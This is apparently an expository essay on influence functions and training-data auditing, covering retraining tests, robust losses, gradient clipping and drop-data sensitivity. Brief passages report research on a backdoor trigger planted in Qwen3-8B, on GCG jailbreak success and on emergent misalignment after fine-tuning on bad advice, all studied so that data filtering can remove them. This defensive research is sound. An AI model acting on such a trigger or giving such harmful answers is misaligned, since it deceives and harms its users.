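Bae and colleagues found only small errors from the straight-line approximation, but a test that deletes 20 random records will seldom include a remote outlier, for which the missing factor of 1/(1 − h) matters most. A test of top-scoring points would also have missed the outlier at (100, 0), which ranked fifth of six by influence on the slope. An auditor should therefore include some records with unusual inputs, whatever their scores.

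The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation also matters. Suppose four deletions have estimated and actual effects of (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), so both correlations are zero. Adding one outlier with both effects equal to 10 raises the Pearson correlation to 0.95, though the estimates are still useless for the other four points. The Spearman correlation rises to 0.56, and it would rise much less if there were more ordinary points. Extreme points may explain why the fully connected network in the table above has a Pearson correlation of −0.55 and a Spearman correlation of 0.01 for the same 20 deletions.

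Rank correlation is the safer summary, but it can't replace a plot. In the six-point example, the estimated and true slope changes have the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.93, yet the estimate for the outlier is far too small. Epifano and colleagues show two plots with Spearman correlations of about 0.85 each, but the estimates follow the actual changes closely in only one of them and show large discrepancies in the other. A plot of actual against estimated changes, with the high-loss points in a different colour, would reveal both problems.

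### Which change does the score estimate?

Two influence scores can disagree even when both are exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that one can call an influence score right or wrong only after choosing the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and the training process that follows. If a score and its retraining test differ in any of these choices, a low correlation between them may not mean that the score is a poor approximation.

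One study compared different ways of defining a training point's influence, using a penalised logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where the effects could be computed accurately. Deleting a point and increasing its weight gave different rankings. The effect of a single training step on a point was almost uncorrelated with the effect that the inverse Hessian predicts for refitting the model. Measuring the logit for the correct class, which is the model's raw output, gave a different ranking from measuring the loss. With all three choices fixed, the ranking became less accurate as the change to the data grew. Most earlier studies had set out to measure this approximation error.

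Whether the influence score measured the logit or the loss also affected a search for wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% wrong labels, and scored each training image by its effect on 5,000 images with verified labels. They then removed the worst-scoring tenth and retrained. With TracIn, test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when the score measured the logit, and by 1.06 when it measured the loss. Removing random images lowered accuracy. However, measuring the logit made the inverse-Hessian method worse at finding the wrong labels.

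They also planted examples that taught the language model Qwen3-8B to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. After they removed the 10% of examples that ranked highest by TracIn with the logit and retrained the model, the trigger worked about 5% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed little.

An auditor who plans to delete records before the next training run should check the influence scores by retraining from scratch and measuring the behaviour that prompted the audit. Retraining from the fitted parameters is a reasonable test for someone who plans to update the existing model.

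In a controlled classification test, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. This wasn't obvious in advance, because Bae and colleagues had found that errors in this calculation caused only a small part of the gap between influence scores and retraining results. But the methods used for large models often simplify the Hessian much more drastically. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes another improvement: training models with several seeds and averaging their scores. This reduces the part of each score that comes from the randomness of a single training run.

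### Retraining on random subsets

Researchers now often train on many random subsets of the data instead of deleting single points. For each test example, they add up the scores of the points in each subset and use the total to predict how a model trained on that subset will perform. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and results, averaged over test examples. In one test on the language model GPT-2, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training text. It takes the retraining results from a public release, so researchers can compare another scoring method on them without training new models.

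Random seeds make this correlation too low. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how large the effect is. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and let R be the number of seeds per subset. For Pearson correlation,

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

The estimated λ was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and, for the language models GPT-2 and BERT, 0.39 and 0.19. With λ = 3.43, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.24 with one seed and 0.39 with five. A low correlation can come from noisy retraining as well as from bad scores, and adding more subsets doesn't remove the error caused by that noise.

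Two seeds per subset are enough to correct for the noise between training runs. Suppose the averages of two runs have a variance of 10 across subsets, and repeated runs on the same subset have a variance of 8. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 4, which leaves a variance of 6 from the subsets themselves. The correction raises an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.40 × √(10/6), or about 0.52. Using a correction of this kind, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed method with two to five times fewer retrainings.

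Random subsets are less useful for finding outliers that mask one another. A random half of the data leaves out both copies of a duplicated record about a quarter of the time, but it almost never leaves out all 150 of Hammoudeh and Lowd's planted zeros. Scores that miss such a group can still do well on this test. Averaging over many test examples also gives little weight to an outlier that changes only a few predictions.

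### Removing data from language models

With language models, researchers usually delete whole groups of examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every training sentence that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. When only the model trained on all the data had learned the property, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences. They ran the test on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the property.

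*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports a similar check that took 270 training runs for a model with only 67 million parameters. It cautions that the check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The scores may also miss groups of redundant sentences that mask one another.

An auditor may care more about whether deleting the top-ranked examples improves the model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They removed the top 20% and trained models from three families on the rest. Compared with training on all the data, this lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated method for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, by up to 22%. Their filtering also did better than filtering by a language-model judge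 or an earlier gradient method, and the models largely kept their other abilities.

Reddy and colleagues left out the Hessian, arguing that they needed only a ranking. That argument is weak by itself, because the Hessian can change the order of the scores and even their signs. The retraining results support their filter better, though they measure the effect of a group of nearly 188,000 examples, not of any single example.

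In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full test. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their main experiments used 5,900 examples of bad career advice and a 7-billion-parameter model. For each deletion they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four starting points and three data orders. Another language model judged the answers to 44 questions.

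| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the examples that the WildGuard classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Paulo and colleagues also found that neither the examples' training loss nor their length was very predictive. This is close to the equal-loss comparison and suggests that the influence ranking contained information that the loss did not.

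One experiment also tested the middle of the ranking by dividing the ranked examples into ten equal groups and training on one group at a time. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential group lowered it by about 20. The rate generally fell from the most to the least influential group, though not at every step.

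Paulo and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues both scaled the gradients to unit length. Sindlinger and colleagues did this to keep outliers with large gradients from dominating. Both sets of results are therefore evidence for normalised scores, and don't show whether high-loss examples belong at the top of the ranking, where plain influence would have put them. Paulo and colleagues also found that a ranking worked best on the model used to produce it. An auditor who switches models should recompute the scores and repeat at least the group deletions.

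## Deciding what to do with a flagged point

A high score is a reason to compare a record with its source, such as the original form or the person who filled it in, but it doesn't show that the record is wrong. The auditor should decide what to do based on that comparison.

| What the auditor finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A wrong value, and someone can supply the right one | Correct it |
| A wrong value that nobody can recover, or a record that doesn't belong in the data | Remove it |
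| A record that is less reliable than the others, by an amount someone can estimate | Give it less weight |
| An accurate record that belongs in the data | Keep it, and report the result with and without it if the conclusion depends on it |
| An accurate record with too few others like it | Collect more, or restore missing ones |
| Too many suspect records to check by hand | Change the loss |

Huang and colleagues use a sample of about 130 saltmarsh sparrows as a test case. One bird determines the sign of a regression coefficient for head length, which is −0.69 with the bird and 0.40 without it. The bird may belong to another species, somebody may have mistyped a measurement, or the record may be correct. An auditor should remove a bird of another species, correct a typing mistake and keep a correct record, but the score would be the same in all three cases.

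Correcting a record is usually better than removing it when the right value is available. In the six-point example, removing the outlier at (10, 0) and correcting it to (10, 10) both restore a slope of 1. But if the labels contained some noise, the slope's variance would be 6.3 times as large after removal as after correction, because no other point lies far from the rest.

### Four children in the hospital data

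Sometimes every flagged record is accurate and the problem is how the data were selected. Koh and Liang, for example, filtered hospital data in a way that left only 4 of the 24 children, including all 3 who had been readmitted. Those 4 records had by far the most influence on the prediction for a misclassified child.

The scores also differed in sign, because the one child who was not readmitted was very helpful and the other three were very harmful. Koh and Liang calculated how much each input contributed to the influence of these four records, and much of it came from the input that marks a patient as a child. This gives the auditor a reason to examine children as a group instead of looking for four separate mistakes.

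As a simplified example of what deletion would do, suppose a logistic regression has an unpenalized coefficient for being a child. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to that coefficient is zero, so the average predicted probability for the children in the training set equals their actual readmission rate. That rate is 12.5% if all 24 children are kept and 75% if only the 4 that pass the filter are kept.

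If the auditor deletes the three harmful records, the children's readmission rate in the training data falls to 0%. The model would then classify most test children correctly, but it would predict that hospitals never readmit a child. If the auditor deletes all four, the data contain no information about children, and the model has to predict their readmission from the other inputs alone. Koh and Liang balanced the training data between the two outcomes, so those predictions would probably average nearer 50% than 12.5%.

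Weighting can repair the rate if the auditor knows how the filter worked. The one remaining child without a readmission stands for 21 such children, so giving that record a weight of 21 restores the rate to 3/24. But the estimate then depends almost entirely on one child. The effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 24²/444, or about 1.3 records. It is better to restore the 20 missing records, or to collect new ones if they are gone.

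The auditor could not detect the filter from the four records alone. They have to compare the group's size and readmission rate in the training set with those in the hospitals' own records.

### Giving some records less weight

Down-weighting makes sense when a record is noisy to a known degree. In least squares, if one instrument's errors have twice the standard deviation of another's, its labels should get a quarter of the weight, because its error variance is four times as large.

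Using the influence score itself as the weight is harder to justify. In *Robust Influence-based Training Methods for Noisy Brain MRI*, Van, Carey and Wu (2024) trained a brain tumour classifier for a few epochs and scored each training image by its effect on the loss over a validation set. They then rescaled the scores to weights between 1 and 2 and continued training with those weights. The harmful images got the higher weights, to give them more influence on the model, although an auditor might expect them to get the lower ones.

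Van and colleagues report that giving extra weight to training images with harmful influence scores made the model more robust to noise. The influence function predicts the opposite, since a harmful score means that extra weight on the image raises the validation loss. One possible explanation is that the noise was in the scans and the test scans were noisy too, so the difficult training images may have resembled them. Doubling the weight of a mislabeled image would give no such benefit and would reinforce the error.

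The rescaling is also sensitive to outliers. If ordinary scores lie between −1 and 1 and a single image scores 99, the ordinary images all get weights between 1.00 and 1.02, and the weighting does almost nothing except double the weight of that one image.

### Robust losses and their derivatives

An auditor who can't check every suspect record may instead choose a loss that limits how much any one record can affect the fit. Squared loss sets no such limit, because a point's pull on its fitted value, called its loss factor, is 2|r|, which grows without bound as the residual r gets larger in magnitude.

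Huber's loss equals r² up to a threshold k and continues beyond it as a straight line, 2k|r| − k². The pull therefore grows to 2k and stays there. Least absolute deviations uses |r| as the loss, so every point with a non-zero residual pulls equally hard. Tukey's biweight has a pull of

2|r| (1 − r²/c²)²

for residuals smaller than a cutoff c, and zero beyond it. The pull is strongest at about 0.45c and then weakens, so the fit ignores a sufficiently distant label altogether.

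| Residual | Squared loss | Huber, k = 2 | Biweight, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

These losses work well against odd labels at ordinary inputs, where the false record keeps a large residual. They can fail when the inputs are odd too, as happens with the six points.

| Fit | Slope |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.053 |
| Huber, any threshold above 2.37 | −0.053 |
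| Huber, threshold 1 | −0.110 |
| Least absolute deviations | −0.25 |
| Biweight, cutoff 5, starting from the least-squares line | −0.08 |
| Biweight, cutoff 5, starting from y = x | 1 |
| Least trimmed squares, leaving out one point | 1 |

The largest residual in the least-squares fit is 2.37, at the accurate point (4, 4). With any threshold above that, Huber's loss is the same as squared loss near the fitted line, so the fit doesn't change. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes the fit worse, because it caps the pull of the accurate points (0, 0), (3, 3) and (4, 4), while the outlier, whose residual is only 0.71, keeps its full pull.

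Least absolute deviations is the limiting case. The line with slope −0.25 passes through (2, 2) and the outlier, and its absolute residuals add up to 7.5. The total for y = x is 10, all from the outlier, so the first line fits better by this criterion.

With the biweight, the fitted line depends on where the search starts. The usual algorithm repeatedly refits the line, weighting each point by its residual from the previous fit. If it starts from the least-squares line, the outlier gets a weight of 0.87, more than (0, 0) or (4, 4), and the algorithm converges close to that line. If it starts from y = x, the outlier's residual of 10 is beyond the cutoff, so the outlier gets no weight and the line doesn't change. The total loss is lower on y = x, at 8.3 against 11.2, but the algorithm only takes steps that reduce the loss, and from the least-squares line those steps don't lead to y = x.

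Least trimmed squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals after leaving out the points that line fits worst. With one of the six points left out, the result is y = x, which fits the other five exactly. Fitting by least squares and then deleting the worst-fitting point would instead delete (4, 4) and lower the slope to −0.083.

The auditor has to choose how many points to leave out, and that number must be at least the number of outliers. If the data contains two copies of the outlier, leaving out only one point doesn't restore the slope, because the line y = x still has a loss of 100 on the other copy.

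### Clipping each example's gradient

Neural networks are usually trained by small steps along the gradient, so one can limit a record's pull directly. Per-example clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C:

g × min(1, C / ‖g‖).

For a line fitted with squared loss, the gradient from one point is g = −2r x, where r is the residual and x includes a 1 for the intercept. Clipping this gradient to a maximum norm C is the same as using Huber loss with a separate residual threshold for each point, C/(2‖x‖). Points with inputs far from zero get a lower threshold, whereas ordinary Huber loss uses the same threshold for every point.

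That changes the result on the six points. In the least-squares fit, the outlier has a modest residual but the longest gradient, at 26.4 compared with 19.5 for (4, 4). Any limit C below 26.4 therefore reduces the outlier's pull and gives a slope of 1 − 0.04C, which is 0.60 for a limit of 10 and 0.96 for a limit of 1.

The improvement depends on the units. If we record the inputs in hundreds, so that 10 becomes 0.1, all six input vectors have almost the same length. Clipping then acts on the residuals alone, and with a small limit the line approaches the least-absolute-deviations line.

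Many training programs clip the average gradient of a batch, which offers less protection than clipping each example's gradient. Suppose 99 examples in a batch have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 1,000. Clipping the average shortens the whole step but leaves the outlier's share of it unchanged. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging makes the outlier's contribution no larger than any other example's.

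In a classifier, the loss factor already has a ceiling, so clipping matters most late in training, when the model fits most examples well. An ordinary example may then have a gradient of 0.001 and a misclassified one a gradient of 1. Clipping at 0.01 reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 10. Clipping has this effect whether the misclassified example has a wrong label or accurately records something rare, so it also slows the learning of rare cases.

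Recent experiments support clipping long gradients only indirectly. In 2025 tests, Chhabra and colleagues removed the 5% of training images with the longest gradients, and test accuracy rose by 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points on all four sets of human-labelled photographs. Removal is harsher than clipping, and many of the images had wrong labels, so clipping could improve accuracy much less on a cleaner dataset.

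### Dropping a little data to test a conclusion

Even when the flagged records are accurate, an auditor may want to know whether a conclusion depends on them. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) examines how small a share of the data one could drop to reverse a conclusion.

The method starts from each record's influence score for the quantity of interest. To find records whose removal would turn a positive effect negative, it sorts the records by how much removing each would lower the estimate, and adds up the predicted reductions until they exceed the estimate. It then refits the model without those records. To test whether the effect would stop being significant, the method uses the lower end of the confidence interval as the quantity of interest.

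| Estimate | Original (standard error) | Records dropped to change the sign | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit and household profit, Mexico | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 0.40 (3.19) |
| Medicaid and not being in poor health, Oregon | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | −0.003 (0.015) |
| Cash transfers and spending, poor households, Mexico | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.6%) | −2.6 (3.5) |
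| Cash transfers and spending, other households, Mexico | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.7%) | −0.6 (6.8) |

All three studies were randomised trials, and both cash-transfer estimates come from the same trial. Dropping 15 of the about 16,500 households in the microcredit trial turned its insignificant negative estimate into a significant positive one. The Medicaid estimate was more than five standard errors from zero, yet dropping two thirds of a percent of respondents reversed its sign.

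#### Why this can happen without outliers

The cash-transfer study had already removed households that spent more than 10,000, all of them in the non-poor group. That group's estimate was still the fragile one, since dropping 3 more households made it statistically insignificant. Broderick and colleagues also simulated 5,000 points with normally distributed inputs and noise around a straight line, so the linear model was correct and no point was aberrant. When the noise in the labels was large compared with the spread of the inputs, dropping under 1% of the points could still change the slope's sign.

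The explanation is a short inequality. Let Δ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion, and let σ be the standard error multiplied by √n, which stays roughly constant as the data grow. The method predicts that dropping a share α of the records can reverse the conclusion if

Δ/σ ≤ T,

where T depends on α and the shape of the distribution of influence scores. For α = 1%, T is 0.027 if the scores follow a normal distribution, and it can never exceed 0.1.

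A significance test instead compares Δ/σ with 1.96/√n, a threshold that shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 records the threshold is 0.0196, so an estimate with a ratio of 0.025 is significant. With a million records, the same ratio puts the estimate 25 standard errors from zero. In both cases, dropping the right 1% of records would reverse the estimate.

Outliers increase σ, which makes the other scores small by comparison and so reduces T. The increase in σ usually matters more than the reduction in T, so an auditor can reduce the sensitivity somewhat by removing outliers. The rest of the sensitivity comes from a weak effect in noisy data.

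Chance would almost never produce these worst cases. Dropping a random 1% of records typically moves an estimate by about a tenth of a standard error, while dropping the worst 1% moves it by 2.7 standard errors when there are 10,000 records and the scores are normally distributed. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating results that fail the test as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them. That seems right when every record is accurate.

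#### When the approximation misses the records

Broderick and colleagues themselves found one case where their method failed. In a model that combined seven microcredit trials, they looked for the 0.5% of records whose removal would most reduce a measure of how much the effect varied between countries. The method predicted that the logarithm of this measure would fall from −2.3 to −4.1, but when they refitted the model without those records, it rose to −0.2.

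Remote outliers cause a more common failure. Huang and colleagues put one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) among 1,000 points with a slope of about −1. The fitted slope becomes nearly 1, and removing that point would make it negative again. The approximation selects an ordinary point instead, and its result implies that no sign change is possible. With the six points and the outlier at (100, 0), it also selects the accurate point (4, 4) instead of the outlier.

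The approximation also failed on real house prices from Ames, Iowa. In a sample of 340 houses, the fitted price rises by 208 dollars per square foot of swimming pool, but it falls by 7 dollars per square foot when three of the houses are removed. Neither the approximation nor a sum of exact single-record effects found those three houses, because they mask one another's influence.

If the refitted model reverses the conclusion, the auditor has proof that the conclusion depends on the removed records, but if the method finds no such records, they may still exist. Huang and colleagues recommend plotting the data and running a greedy search that uses exact deletion effects. On 75,000 simulated records with 50 inputs, that search took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the approximation. For a single least-squares coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig's exact search is another option.

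#### How much influence is too much?

Even perfect data has a most influential group of records, so a large maximum influence has to be judged against what would be expected by chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives the distribution of the largest influence in least squares when the records are an ordinary random sample. For groups of a fixed size, this distribution depends on the tails of the inputs and residuals. If either has heavy tails, a very large influence is less surprising.

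To apply the test, an auditor sets the suspect group aside, divides the remaining records into blocks and finds the largest influence in each. The auditor uses these maxima to estimate the expected distribution of the largest influence, correcting for the blocks being smaller than the full sample. The test then gives the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one. A small probability suggests that the group differs from the rest of the data, but accurate records of rare cases could produce it as easily as a typing mistake.

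### What removal can cost

Deleting the records with the highest loss often improves average accuracy when many labels are wrong. In experiments by Chhabra and colleagues, it raised test accuracy on all four sets of photographs. But average accuracy barely reflects how well a model does on rare groups. Suppose 1,000 records include 30 with wrong labels and 20 accurate ones from a small group, and the model fits all 50 worse than the rest. Deleting the 50 records with the highest loss removes every wrong label, but also all the data on that group. If the group also makes up 2% of the test set, getting every member wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

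Koh and Liang's filter is direct evidence of this harm. It removed 20 accurate records, a tenth of a percent of the training set, and the model then misclassified many of the test children. They chose those records by outcome rather than loss, but filtering by loss would also have distorted the children's readmission rate. If a model gives every child a 12.5% probability of readmission, the 3 readmitted children have a loss of 2.08 each and the other 21 have a loss of 0.13 each. Deleting the high-loss records would leave a readmission rate of zero among the children.

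The same thing can happen to any group in which one outcome is uncommon. Examples with the less common outcome have higher loss, so a loss filter removes them first, and the model becomes too confident in the usual outcome. The remaining data will appear to support that confidence, so an auditor should test the new model on data that hasn't been through the same filter.

In a regression, removing points with large residuals also makes the result look more precise. In the microcredit trial, dropping a single household reduced the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. If that household's profit was real, the larger standard error is more accurate, because household profits do vary that much. A robust loss similarly gives real extreme values less weight, which is a problem when the purpose is to estimate a mean. If nine households earn nothing and one earns 1,000, the mean is 100 and the median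 is 0, and only the mean multiplied by ten gives their total income.

### What an audit record should contain

The auditor should document the audit so that someone who wasn't involved can repeat it and disagree with it. The documentation should begin with the question the auditor asked, and identify the version of the data, the model and the checkpoint. It should also include the exact score used, with any normalisation or damping, how many examples people read, and how they chose them. If the auditor set a rule for removing points, they should note whether they set it before or after seeing how it changed the result.

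Each record that somebody inspected needs its own entry, including those that the auditor kept. The entry should give:

- the original values, so that someone can reverse the decision
- the score, training loss and, where available, leverage
- the source that the reader checked, and what it showed
- the action and the reason for it, with "could not determine" as an acceptable finding

The entries for the four children would show that all four records matched the hospital's files, that the training set contained 4 of the 24 children, and that the auditor asked for the other 20.

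The auditor should also count the removals for each group and outcome, since a table of these counts would have revealed the missing children immediately. The record should give the main results before and after the changes, with accuracy for each group as well as overall. If a conclusion depends on a few accurate data points, the record should list them and give the estimate without them.
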